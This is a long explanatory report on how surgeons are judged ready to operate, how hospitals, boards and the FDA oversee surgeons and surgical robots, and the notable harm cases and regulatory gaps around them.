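*The Path to Independence* (Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues, 2026) examined the ratings of 9,966 residents at 344 programmes from the system's first two years. For gallbladder operations, 52.5% of third-year residents averaged at least 3. More than half of residents reached that average in the second year for soft tissue infections, but only in the fourth for colon disease and inguinal hernia. Residents mostly reached it later for harder operations, which suggests that the ratings reflect their ability. However, supervisors know what year a resident is in, and may partly be rating what they expect of someone at that stage.

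Each resident also has few ratings. Diaconescu and colleagues had 58,914 ratings of operations, or about six per resident, spread over every kind of surgery. From 2028, applicants for the written examination must submit a profile of their ratings, though the board's booklet gives no minimum they must reach.

### Whether ratings of skill predict complications

*Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (Birkmeyer and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known evidence that surgeons can judge each other's operating. Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video on qualities such as gentleness with tissue and economy of movement, without knowing whose it was. Average scores ran from 2.6 to 4.8 out of 5. The researchers compared these scores with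 outcomes for 10,343 patients in a state registry.

Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications and 0.26% died, compared with 5.2% and 0.05% for the highest-rated quarter. These differences are large given that each surgeon was rated on one video, but each quarter contained only five surgeons, all volunteers who chose which video to send. The highest-rated surgeons also did the operation more often, so practice, experienced teams or better care after surgery could explain part of the gap.

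Stulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between Surgeon Technical Skills and Patient Outcomes*, repeated the exercise with 17 surgeons who removed part of the colon. Complication rates were 15.5% for surgeons with higher ratings and 20.6% for those with lower ones. The ratings of this one operation also predicted complications across all the operations these surgeons performed. However, Scally and colleagues (2016) found that the Michigan surgeons' ratings were unrelated to how much weight their patients had lost a year later.

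All these surgeons were already in practice. Ratings that programmes give their own residents have predicted patient outcomes less well. Kendrick and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Surgical Resident Competency Ratings With Patient Outcomes*, followed general surgeons into their first years of practice. Patients of surgeons rated proficient at the end of residency had no fewer complications than patients of those rated lower. New surgeons may take on easier patients, which would hide real differences in skill. The ratings may also have contained little information. They came from an older system than the entrustment ratings, which are too new to have been properly tested against patient outcomes.

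The benefit of practice is better established. Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied 55 surgeons who had taken up keyhole gallbladder removal when it was new. In 8,839 operations they caused 15 bile duct injuries, about 90% of them within a surgeon's first 30 cases. In a statistical model, the risk of injury fell steeply, from 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation to 0.17% in the fiftieth, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were so few injuries.

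Those surgeons were already qualified, and many of their early patients bore the risk of their learning. Residents now do their early cases with an experienced surgeon beside them. Caldwell, Wood and colleagues found in *Failing to prepare* that residents graduating in 2023 had logged an average of 143 gallbladder removals, well beyond the steep part of that curve.

### How many graduates are ready

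George and colleagues (2017), in *Readiness of US General Surgery Residents for Independent Practice*, collected ratings that 444 supervisors gave 536 residents after 10,130 operations. Supervisors rated 77.1% of final-year residents' performances in core operations as ready for practice or better. The researchers estimated that a typical resident in the last week of training had a 90.5% chance of such a rating for an average core operation on an average patient. The chance was lower for difficult operations and complicated patients.

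Supervisors gave residents less independence than these ratings would suggest. In the last six months of training, residents performed the most common core operations under supervision but without help in only a third of cases. *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026) cites a similar finding from cancer surgery, where trainees who performed at a practice-ready level got the lowest degree of supervision less than a quarter of the time. Many new surgeons therefore start work with a long record of operating well beside a teacher but only a short record of operating without help, which is the record more relevant to their patients.

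Surgeons disagree, largely by age, about whether training leaves new surgeons ready for practice. Lazar and colleagues describe a survey by the American College of Surgeons in which 90% of younger surgeons thought they had been ready, while senior surgeons said that more than half of their younger colleagues were not. In *Transition to Independent Surgical Practice and Burnout Among Early Career General Surgeons*, 92% of 88 new surgeons were satisfied with the operating skills they had gained in residency, but only 15% of those contacted had replied. Both groups have reasons to misjudge, since few people want to call themselves unprepared and older surgeons may remember their own training too fondly.

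The American Medical Association reports that 76% of the graduates who finished in 2024, and whose plans were known, went on to further training rather than straight into practice. Many wanted to specialise. Of the younger surgeons in the College's survey who had done a fellowship, 20% said they did it partly because they didn't feel ready.

### Why a sample of operations is informative about a surgeon

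A graduating resident might have removed 143 gallbladders without injuring a bile duct. That record alone is weak evidence that the resident is safe, as it would be for a robot. The surgeons in Moore and Bennett's study injured a duct in about 0.2% of operations overall. A resident whose true rate was 1%, five or six times as high, would still have about a one in four chance of causing no injuries in 143 operations. The clean record may also partly reflect the work of a supervisor, who was there to prevent injuries.

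Supervisors can reasonably forecast how a resident will operate alone because they know much more than how many patients the resident has injured. The resident applies the same knowledge of anatomy, including the usual variations in the bile ducts, to every patient. By asking why a structure must be the cystic duct, a supervisor learns how the resident is likely to reason next time. Oral examiners test this reasoning on more cases by asking about patients the candidate has never met.

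People can also notice that something is odd without having seen it before. Inflammation sometimes sticks the tissues together so firmly that the surgeon can't get the critical view. A competent surgeon who can't identify the duct will stop cutting, and can then X-ray the bile ducts, remove only part of the gallbladder, change to open surgery or call a colleague. The step from a rating of 3 to 4 is so important because a surgeon who recognises the limits of their ability in time doesn't need to have practised every difficult case.

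Supervisors also benefit from having trained many people before. Residents learn in similar ways and tend to make similar mistakes, so a teacher knows which weaknesses to look for and which usually disappear with practice. Stulberg and colleagues found that ratings of one colon operation predicted how patients fared after other operations, which supports the idea that a surgeon's skill carries over. It is much less certain whether a robot's test results would carry over in the same way.

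Even in the operation they do most, surgeons don't always notice that something is wrong, and when they don't, they have no reason to call for help. *Causes and prevention of laparoscopic bile duct injuries* (Way et al., 2003) analysed 252 injuries and attributed 97% to an illusion in which the surgeon mistook the wrong duct for the right one, and only 3% to poor technique.

### Rare operations, lenient teachers and fading skills

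Predictions of how a surgeon will perform are weakest for operations that residents seldom do. Residents can meet the minimum for pancreas operations by doing five, which is hardly enough to show how they will handle the next one. Entrustment ratings are also scarce for less common work. In the rating system's first year, supervisors gave 10,770 ratings for gallbladder disease and 131 for severe pancreatitis, according to *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement*. *SIMPL data, complex procedures*, a national analysis, found that chief residents had limited readiness for weight-loss surgery and advanced operations on the oesophagus and stomach.

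Surgeons may perform an operation often but rarely use one of the skills it can require. For example, X-raying the bile ducts during gallbladder surgery helps when the anatomy is unclear, which is when a patient most needs a good surgeon. Caldwell and colleagues found that residents' average experience of this fell from 25.1 cases in 2012–13 to 21.6 in 2022–23, even as they removed more gallbladders.

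Teachers may also rate residents too generously. They have often worked beside a resident for years, and a poor rating can mean an awkward conversation and months of extra teaching. *SIMPL data, complex procedures* found that residents and supervisors rated the same performances differently and that readiness varied considerably between programmes. The American Board of Surgery wants programmes to train everyone who gives ratings, to make the ratings more reliable. Srivastava and Fox list 442 citations that ACGME issued to general surgery programmes in 2024–25 for breaking its rules. The most common subject was the evaluation of residents, with 72 citations.

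Even an accurate judgement at graduation goes out of date. A surgeon may stop doing an operation for several years, or lose steadiness or eyesight with age. Regular practice can lapse even during residency. *We're talking about practice*, a survey at one residency, found that only one of the 14 residents who had passed the keyhole simulator test still practised regularly. To remain certified, surgeons must pass a recurring assessment, which the American Board of Surgery's *2024 Continuous Certification Knowledge Gaps Report* (2024) describes as 40 questions based on journal articles, with up to two attempts at each. The assessment can reveal that a surgeon has stopped reading journals, but it is mostly up to colleagues and the hospital to notice if the surgeon now operates badly.

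## Licences, hospital privileges and professional discipline

A surgeon who has finished training still needs permission to operate, and can lose it. In the United States, a state medical board issues the licence to practise medicine, and each hospital grants privileges, which allow a surgeon to perform specific procedures there. Board certification is a private credential that hospitals take into account. Hospitals can observe how a surgeon operates much more easily than state boards can, so the system depends heavily on how hospitals respond to the problems they see.

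### What each permission covers

A US medical licence covers the whole of medicine. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Medical board opinion on practice drift* (2023) endorses a 2016 statement by the Federation of State Medical Boards, which calls the licence a "general undifferentiated license". Applicants need a medical degree, passes in national examinations and some training after medical school. The licence itself would not stop a psychiatrist from removing a gallbladder. The federation relies on the psychiatrist's conscience, the hospital and a well-informed patient to prevent that.

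A specialty board such as the American Board of Surgery can decide only who may hold its certificate, according to *Applying Principles of Evolutionary Biology to Plastic Surgery at an Organizational Level*. A surgeon who lost the certificate might have trouble keeping a hospital post, but could still operate legally.

Only the hospital approves surgeons for particular operations. A general surgeon might have privileges for gallbladder and hernia surgery but not for pancreatic surgery, and might need separate approval to use a robot.

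| Permission or credential | Who decides | Main evidence | What the surgeon can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| State licence | State medical board | Medical degree, national examinations, some training after medical school | The right to practise in that state, wholly or in part |
| Board certification | Private specialty board | Completed residency, written and oral examinations | The certificate |
| Hospital privileges | The hospital's governing board, advised by its doctors | Licence, training, operations performed, references, past claims and discipline | Permission to do some or all procedures at that hospital |

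### How hospitals check their surgeons

Hospitals often make new privileges provisional until a proctor, an experienced surgeon who watches the newcomer's first cases, reports that the newcomer is ready. Afterwards they rely mainly on peer review. Surgical departments hold regular meetings where surgeons present deaths and serious complications, and colleagues ask what the surgeon could have done differently. If one surgeon's cases cause concern, a committee of doctors can examine them and recommend retraining, supervision or the loss of some privileges.

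US states generally keep peer review confidential so that doctors will speak frankly. As a result, other hospitals and future patients may never hear what the review committee found. The committee's members may also be the surgeon's friends or competitors, and a busy surgeon earns the hospital a lot of money.

Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank in 1986, partly to stop incompetent doctors from hiding their history by moving to another state. Oshel and Steinbrook describe how it works in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Licensing boards and hospitals must report certain actions against doctors, and insurers must report malpractice payments. Hospitals must check the data bank before appointing a doctor, and at least every two years for all their medical staff. The public can't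 use it to look up a named doctor.

Hospitals must report to the data bank when a doctor loses privileges for more than 30 days or resigns during an investigation, but they need not report shorter suspensions. *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* explains that a malpractice payment is recorded only if an organisation makes it on behalf of an individual doctor. Payments made on behalf of a group practice or from a doctor's own pocket therefore do not appear.

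### Revalidation in Britain

The General Medical Council (GMC) licenses doctors throughout the United Kingdom. Since December 2012 it has also required them to revalidate, normally every five years. Doctors meet an appraiser each year to discuss evidence about their work, including complaints, serious incidents and, at least once in each five-year cycle, feedback from patients and colleagues. The responsible officer, a senior doctor who is often the hospital's medical director, then advises the GMC to renew the licence or postpone the decision, or reports that the doctor hasn't taken part. The GMC makes the decision and can withdraw the licence.

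Revalidation requires every British doctor to show evidence of their current work, whereas US licence renewal largely leaves that check to hospitals. But nobody has to watch the surgeon operate, and the surgeon collects much of the evidence. Revalidation is more likely to catch a surgeon who attracts complaints than one whose patients don't realise they had a bad operation.

### Whether certified surgeons get better results

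Japanese surgeons certified in operations on the oesophagus have slightly better results than those who aren't. *Outcome research on esophagectomy analyzed using nationwide databases in Japan* reports that 1.7% of certified surgeons' patients died, compared with 2.2% of other surgeons' patients. The gut leaked where the surgeon had rejoined it in 13.2% and 14.0% of cases respectively. The difference in mortality amounts to five deaths in every 1,000 operations, but certification probably didn't cause all of it, since certified surgeons may also work in better hospitals.

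The society that awards Japan's certificate for advanced liver and pancreas surgery must first approve the applicant's surgical proficiency. *Trends in the Outcomes of Advanced Hepatobiliary‐Pancreatic Surgery* gives pass rates between 37% and 53% for 2021 to 2023. The society also requires any institution where at least 5% of patients die within 90 days, measured over three years, to send it a detailed account of the deaths. The American Board of Surgery doesn't routinely watch candidates operate, so its certificate might predict results less well than Japan's.

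Studies of American doctors who treat heart attacks differ on whether certification is linked to lower mortality. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a study of 101,251 Medicare patients in which certified doctors followed recommended treatment more often, but their patients were no less likely to die. Another study found lower mortality among certified doctors' patients. A review of *Empirical findings of fitness-for-duty evaluations* cites evidence that boards less often disciplined internists who had done well in their certification examination. Certification seems to be a mildly favourable sign, but it is little guide to how someone operates.

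### What malpractice claims reveal

Some doctors face far more malpractice claims than others. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* analysed 66,426 claims that insurers and others paid on behalf of 54,099 US doctors between 2005 and 2014. About 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of the claims.

Chance alone would give some doctors two claims and most doctors none, so these figures don't show that 1% of doctors are dangerous. The study's percentages imply about 870,000 doctors, with an average of 0.076 claims each. If claims had fallen on them at random, doctors with two or more would have accounted for about 7% of claims. The actual share was more than four times as high, so chance was not the only cause. Part of the difference came from the type of work, since neurosurgeons were four times as likely as psychiatrists to have another paid claim.

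Past claims predict future ones. Doctors with three paid claims had a 24% chance of another within two years, about three times the risk for doctors with one. A hospital would have good reason to look closely at such a surgeon's cases, but automatic dismissal would be hard to justify, because three-quarters of these doctors would have no further paid claim in that time. Insurers also sometimes settle weak claims without consulting the doctor, according to the FSMB's *About Physician Discipline*. Some boards investigate when a doctor reaches a set number of settlements, which seems sensible.

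### How often boards act

State boards can reprimand or fine doctors, order more training, restrict what they do, or suspend or revoke their licences. They can suspend a licence at once if patients are in immediate danger. Otherwise the doctor has a right to a fair process, which takes time. When one state disciplines a doctor, the FSMB sends an alert within 24 hours to the other states where that doctor holds a licence.

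Medical boards rarely take serious action against doctors. Oshel and Steinbrook used the data bank's records to count actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, and found that boards took 1,196 in 2023. The average for 2021 to 2023 was 0.81 per 1,000 doctors a year, or roughly 24 per 1,000 doctors over a 30-year career.

The rate also varies by state. Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year and neighbouring Indiana's took 0.17. Oshel and Steinbrook reasonably assume that Ohio's doctors aren't 11 times worse than Indiana's. Pennsylvania's main board, which licenses almost 56,000 doctors, went from 84 serious actions in 2017 to none in 2023, a fall so steep that missing reports may explain some of it. Nobody knows the right rate, but differences this large mean that at least some boards are disciplining too many doctors or too few.

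Many disciplinary cases have nothing to do with a doctor's skill. The Maine Board of Licensure in Medicine's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 33 actions, three for incompetence and 13 for unprofessional conduct. In North Carolina, however, poor quality of care was the leading cause of action in 2025. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* records 3,938 new cases, 1,545 of them mainly about substandard care other than prescribing. Neither board's figures separate surgeons from other doctors.

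Most sanctions stop well short of ending a career. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians* covers all licensing reports to the data bank from 2003 to 2013. Among reports unrelated to sexual misconduct, 7.6% involved a revoked licence and 26.3% a reprimand or censure.

Medical boards mostly learn about bad surgeons from other people's reports. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) acknowledges that doctors and hospitals report too little, and in 2016 it adopted a policy urging them to report more. The cases of Christopher Duntsch and Ian Paterson show how patients can be harmed when doctors and hospitals don't report.

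### Duntsch and Paterson

Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon, started work at a hospital in Plano, near Dallas, in 2011. One of his patients, a friend, came out of neck surgery unable to move his arms and legs. In March 2012 another patient bled to death after a routine back operation. The hospital let Duntsch resign that spring with a letter that disclosed no problem, and didn't report him to the data bank.

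A hospital in Dallas then gave him temporary privileges. Within days, in July 2012, one patient suffered a fatal stroke and another, Mary Efurd, was left with permanent nerve damage. Other surgeons complained to the Texas Medical Board, but it didn't suspend his licence until June 2013, and he operated elsewhere in the meantime. In 2017 a jury convicted him of injuring Efurd and sentenced him to life in prison.

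His training programme and the licensing board had both approved him although he was unsafe. Within months, the hospital in Plano had strong evidence against him, but it removed him from its own operating rooms without warning the next hospital. Nobody had reported him to the data bank, so a hospital that checked it would have found no warning about him.

Ian Paterson was a breast surgeon in the English Midlands who worked for the National Health Service (NHS) and in private hospitals. He told some patients they needed operations when they didn't. He also gave women with cancer incomplete mastectomies, leaving behind breast tissue and creating a risk that the cancer would return. NHS colleagues raised concerns in 2003, but he kept operating until 2011. The GMC suspended him in 2012, and in 2017 a jury convicted him of wounding patients. He is serving a 20-year sentence.

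Graham James, who led an independent inquiry, reported in 2020 that the health system had failed Paterson's patients at almost every level. Other doctors had seen what he was doing, so detection wasn't the main problem. Managers could have stopped him but didn't for eight years. His patients could do little to protect themselves, because a woman who recovers well from an unnecessary operation has no obvious reason to complain. Revalidation began only after his suspension, so nobody can say whether it would have caught him sooner.

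### The Newcastle heart operation

A competent surgeon can also put patients at risk by taking up a new tool too quickly. In 2015 Stephen Pettitt, a 69-year-old music teacher, had the UK's first robot-assisted repair of the mitral valve, which controls blood flow between two chambers of the heart. The surgeon, at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle, used a da Vinci robot.

According to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, the surgeon had watched four of these operations, practised on a simulator, and arranged most of the important details himself with little or no oversight. He had no one-to-one training on the robot, and the bioethicist Jonathan Ives says in *Regulating Risk in Surgical Innovation* that the surgeon had declined it. Pettitt knew he would be the hospital's first such patient, but Ives says the surgeon didn't tell him that he would be the first in the country or that this might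 make the operation riskier.

The stitches went in badly and the surgeon had to replace some of them. Bleeding then blocked the camera's view. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Robotic surgery and the coroner* recounts that the team changed to open surgery without a plan ready for it. By then the heart was irreparably damaged, and Pettitt died days later.

The surgeon had arranged for two proctors to attend, but both left during the operation. The BBC's *Newcastle robot surgery inquest* reports that they couldn't have taken over anyway, because they weren't registered with the GMC. The inquest heard that conventional surgery would have carried a 1% to 2% risk of death. The coroner found that Pettitt died partly because the surgeon used a robot, and criticised the "absence of any benchmark" for training in new procedures.

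The surgeon's licence gave no assurance in this case, because it covered operations he had never done as well as familiar ones. The hospital had to decide whether he could operate, and it let him go ahead without establishing that he was ready. It later stopped its robotic heart programme and dismissed him.

After the inquest, the Royal College of Surgeons of England (RCS England) called it "wholly unacceptable" for surgeons to perform operations for which they hadn't fully trained (*RCS statement on need for national guidelines*). The College is a professional body that sets standards but doesn't license surgeons. The coroner sent it a formal report on preventing future deaths in January 2019 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Stephen Pettitt*, 2019), and the College published guidance on new techniques that year.

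Ives thinks rules about "innovation" are the wrong remedy. People can't agree on what counts as innovative, and a surgeon who wants to avoid scrutiny can say a technique is already established elsewhere. The word also makes an untested operation sound attractive to patients. He would have surgeons record a risk assessment whenever a change in their practice makes the likely results less certain, even if thousands of other surgeons already work that way. Unlike a rule about innovation, this would cover a surgeon's first operation with a robot that others already use. But it would still depend on surgeons noticing and admitting that they had made their work riskier.

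### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

Fred Taylor had his prostate removed with a da Vinci robot in 2008. His surgeon had done between 80 and 100 such operations by open surgery, but only two with the robot, both with a proctor. Harrison Medical Center in Washington state required only two proctored operations, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. At the trial that followed, experts testified that surgeons needed 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot.

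Taylor was the surgeon's first patient without a proctor, and a poor choice. Intuitive Surgical, the robot's maker, advised surgeons to start with simple cases, to avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more or earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had had three such operations, and the surgeon didn't use the steep tilt because of Taylor's weight. During the operation Taylor suffered a tear in the wall of his rectum. Afterwards he was incontinent and couldn't walk without help, and he died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

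In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it, as well as the surgeon. The surgeon and the hospital had settled, and a jury had cleared Intuitive because it had warned the surgeon. The court set that verdict aside and ordered a new trial because the jury should have been told about the duty to warn the hospital. It reasoned that although doctors are intermediaries between the maker and the patient, the hospital controls doctors' access to the robot and can't set sensible conditions for privileges without knowing the dangers. The court compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual just as its pilots do.

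Eric Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law, and lawyers at Morrison Foerster thought courts in other states were unlikely to follow it. Taylor's surgeon had the warnings and operated anyway, which is an obvious objection to the decision but also the best argument for telling the hospital. A hospital that knew the maker's advice could have refused to let a surgeon operate alone on such a patient so soon. If only the surgeon has the warnings, nobody else knows to overrule him.

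### Training rules for surgeons who use robots

Neither Newcastle nor *Taylor* has led to national training requirements in England. RCS England's *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025), a guide published in December of that year, states that the NHS still has no minimum requirements for training surgeons on robots. It also complains of "a lack of clear and comprehensive descriptions of roles and responsibilities" for hospitals, surgeons, proctors, manufacturers and regulators. The College recommends that established surgeons take these steps before using a robot independently:

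- complete online training, including a course on the particular robot;
- spend about 30 hours on a simulator or laboratory models, scoring above 90% for dexterity and accuracy;
- watch a proctor perform at least two operations;
- perform at least ten operations with a proctor, or five after a fellowship in robotic surgery;
- get approval from a robotic surgery governance group at their hospital, which considers the proctor's reports.

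Surgeons who change to another model of robot would need more training. Under the College's example of continuing checks, most surgeons who hadn't used a robot in more than 60 days would have to pass simulator exercises again or have a colleague observe them.

These steps would very probably have stopped the Newcastle operation, and the College's advice to start with patients whose body mass index is below 30 would have ruled out Taylor. But ten supervised operations may be too few. In Moore and Bennett's study of keyhole gallbladder surgery, most bile duct injuries happened in a surgeon's first 30 cases. The College puts the early learning curve for robots at 20 cases or more, and calls its numbers "indicative" because long-term evidence is sparse.

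The hospital may choose a proctor from a list supplied by the manufacturer, which wants surgeons to start using its robot. The College prefers proctors to be experienced surgeons from the hospital's own staff, but some specialties have few or none in the whole country. A visiting proctor from Europe or the United States may give advice but still can't legally take over the operation, as was the case in Newcastle a decade earlier. The College wants the GMC to offer such proctors temporary registration.

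The gaps will matter more as robots become common. *Training must keep up with robotic surgery expansion to slash NHS backlog* (Tanner, 2025) reports that the NHS performed 70,000 robotic operations in 2023/24 and plans for half a million a year by 2035. A national registry of robotic surgery was still being set up in 2026, according to Clinical Services Journal's *NHS robotic surgery rollout is a “postcode lottery”, warns RCS*.

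The College's steps teach surgeons to operate a robot, which is a different skill from supervising one that acts alone and taking over in time. The College thinks robots able to perform preprogrammed tasks are "probably a long way in the future", though the TSolution One already mills bone according to a plan. The guide would give a hospital that bought a more autonomous system little help in deciding who should supervise it.

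### Stopping an unsafe surgeon

Teachers who judge a trainee ready to operate alone are predicting how the trainee will perform, and they can't withdraw that judgment years later. Hospitals and licensing bodies can act on what the surgeon has done since. A hospital can stop a surgeon from doing one procedure without restricting their other work, while a board can end the surgeon's practice throughout a state. The Newcastle surgeon lost his job and gave up robotic surgery, but he was working in Scotland by the time of the inquest.

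These powers protect later patients better than early ones. Colleagues usually become suspicious only after a patient has been harmed, and more may be harmed while a committee decides what to do. American patients can look up a board's public orders, but peer-review files and the data bank are closed to them. They have to trust that the hospital has checked the surgeon's record and that the surgeon's last hospital told the truth.

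## What device regulators check before a surgical robot is sold

In the United States, state medical boards license only people, and the FDA reviews surgical robots as medical devices. Its reviewers check that the robot works as the maker describes and is safe enough for the uses on its label. How much evidence they require depends mainly on the maker's route to market.

None of these routes was designed with surgical decisions in mind. SAGES, a society of American gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, complained in a 2025 white paper that the device classes suit products with fixed functions. But surgeons now also have tools with sensors, AI and some autonomy.

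### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). It puts robotically assisted surgical devices in class II, according to *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), its notice of a public workshop.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | Example from surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II | Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale | Da Vinci |
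| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no comparable device on sale | That the FDA's controls are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective | MIRA |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical trials | Lasers that reshape the cornea |

A maker seeking 510(k) clearance picks an older device, called a predicate, and argues that the new one is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the maker must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. Most 510(k) applications contain no clinical data.

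Intuitive Surgical has filed 510(k) applications for the da Vinci, including some to change its label. In one, summarised by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the company asked to drop a precaution about cancer outcomes after prostate removal. It submitted a study of past patients to show that overall survival after robotic surgery was not worse by more than a stated margin. This is better evidence than many devices have, but it concerns surgeons using a robot, so it would reveal little about a robot operating alone.

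MIRA is a miniature robot that a surgeon uses to remove part of the colon. Its maker used the FDA's De Novo route, which is for devices without a suitable predicate, meaning a legally marketed device they can be compared with. According to Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*, the FDA's conditions include clinical testing and a compulsory training programme for surgeons and hospitals.

A De Novo decision also affects later products, because other makers can use the new device as a predicate. If the FDA ever authorised a robot this way to remove gallbladders by itself, competitors could seek clearance by comparing their robots with it. The conditions the FDA set for the first robot would then also affect patients treated by all the later ones.

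Premarket approval requires the maker to show that its own device is safe and effective, and to get the FDA's permission for later changes that affect either. The FDA approved the first excimer laser for short sight this way in 1995, after clinical trials. The laser follows a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set it up, so it is closer to an autonomous robot than the da Vinci is.

Agler, the FDA official, warned makers in August 2026 that a class II device might need premarket approval once they add autonomous functions. But autonomy doesn't always lead to that requirement. The FDA cleared Monogram's knee-replacement robot four months before the company announced its first fully autonomous operation on a patient, so the clearance can't have been based on results from that trial.

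Comparing a new device with a predicate makes sense when both do the same job and are used by the same people. A slightly better pair of forceps, for example, doesn't need a large trial. Surgeons, however, aren't licensed on the basis of their similarity to surgeons who already have a licence. The more a robot decides for itself, the more its safety depends on how good its decisions are, and a design similar to the predicate's is weak evidence that they are good.

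### Tools and treatments

The FDA and device makers have argued for years about whether a surgical robot should have to improve patients' long-term health or only work properly as an instrument. The agency used to clear robots as general surgical tools, but by 2021 it was clearing new ones for specific procedures, according to the lawyers Shapiro and Mullen (2021) in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*. They objected that the FDA was regulating robots "almost as if they were therapeutics responsible for long term clinical outcomes".

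In *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021), the FDA reminded patients and doctors that nobody had established that robots were safe and effective for removing a breast or for preventing or treating breast cancer. It had also heard allegations that researchers were running studies of robotic mastectomy without the oversight the law requires.

In December 2025 the FDA nevertheless cleared a da Vinci model for nipple-sparing mastectomy, which removes the breast tissue but keeps the nipple. Two months later a patient-safety group, Harmed Americans for Reform in Medical-Device Safety, petitioned the agency to take the procedure off the label until long-term cancer data exist. The petition begins *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675* (2026), and the regulatory tracker congress.wiki lists it as open for comment.

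The FDA's general page on surgical robots, *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, distinguishes between clearing a robot for a procedure and authorising it for a disease. It lists many kinds of surgery for which the agency has cleared robots, but states that the FDA has authorised none specifically to prevent or treat cancer. Patients may find this distinction hard to follow, since most women who have a mastectomy have it to prevent or treat cancer.

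Shapiro and Mullen's argument is reasonable for teleoperated robots. The surgeon decides how much tissue to remove, and regulators don't ask the maker of a scalpel for five-year survival rates. The argument fails for a robot that decides where to cut, because the patient's survival would partly depend on that choice. The maker of such a robot should have to produce evidence about how patients fare.

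### Where the FDA's authority ends

The FDA regulates devices, and the states regulate the practice of medicine. Federal law bars the FDA from interfering when a doctor chooses a legally marketed device for a patient, even for a use that isn't on the label. A surgeon can therefore use a robot for an operation the FDA never reviewed, if the hospital allows it. If the choice is reckless, the state medical board can discipline the surgeon.

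This division works well enough while the surgeon makes the decisions and the device carries them out, but a robot that decides for itself falls on both sides of it. Suppose the FDA has authorised a level 4 robot for routine gallbladder removal, and during an operation the robot finds that inflammation has hidden the bile ducts. It can continue, remove only part of the gallbladder, or hand over to the supervising surgeon. That choice would plainly be medical practice if a surgeon made it, but when the robot makes it, it is also a function of a device.

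The FDA could ask the maker to test the robot on inflamed gallbladders and could limit the label to simpler cases, but it couldn't stop a surgeon from using the robot on a harder case. The medical board could discipline that surgeon, but it couldn't examine the robot or restrict what it does in other hospitals. Neither body would normally check whether the surgeon could recognise a bad decision by the robot in time to stop it. That would fall to the hospital, which may know less about the software than the maker or the FDA.

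The FDA can require a company to offer a training course as a condition of sale, as it did with the MIRA surgical robot, but it doesn't certify that a particular surgeon has learned anything from it.

### The 2026 draft guidance

In 2015 the FDA held a workshop on the challenges of regulating surgical robots, but it didn't publish draft guidance specifically about them until September 2026. The draft came more than 30 years after a hospital in Sacramento first used a robot in a hip replacement. Medmarc, which insures device companies, believes it is the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre.

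Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, lists the main subjects of the 50-page document. In a teleoperated robot, they matter for these reasons:

- **Stability and latency.** The arms mustn't shake or drift, and a long delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument makes precise work difficult.
- **Motion and position control.** The instrument has to go where the surgeon sends it.
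- **Visualisation.** The surgeon usually can't see or touch the tissue directly, so a poor picture can lead to a wrong cut.
- **Software, wireless links and cybersecurity.** A fault, interference or an intruder could stop the robot or move it.
- **Sterilisation.** Instruments that enter the body must not carry infection from one patient to the next.
- **Clinical data, labelling and training.** The robot may pass every bench test and still give poor results in the hands of surgeons who don't know its limits.

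Most of the engineering tests check whether a robot carries out a surgeon's commands accurately, so an autonomous robot could pass them and still select the wrong duct to cut. Some of the tests would still be useful in a different form. Latency, for example, would matter when a supervising surgeon presses the stop button, because the instrument may travel several millimetres before it halts.

The FDA left autonomous robots and remote teleoperation out of the draft guidance, although it told makers that some of its recommendations might be relevant to these technologies. It also left out robots that steer catheters through blood vessels. The stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding are therefore outside the guidance for two reasons.

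The draft guidance's scope is less clear for robots already on sale. According to Medmarc, the draft describes the devices it covers as teleoperated, but also as under a practitioner's "direct control or supervision". A bone-milling robot works under supervision but isn't teleoperated, so its maker could argue either way about whether the guidance applies.

Guidance isn't binding, so a maker may propose another way to meet the law, and reviewers may accept it. But the conditions in a De Novo decision are legal requirements.

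### Comments and the December workshop

Industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal tests and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device companies, wrote on 23 November that the guidance should be "more risk based and less prescriptive", in the words of Targeted News Service. The news service also reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association made a similar request and wants the FDA to clarify what it expects on cybersecurity and training.

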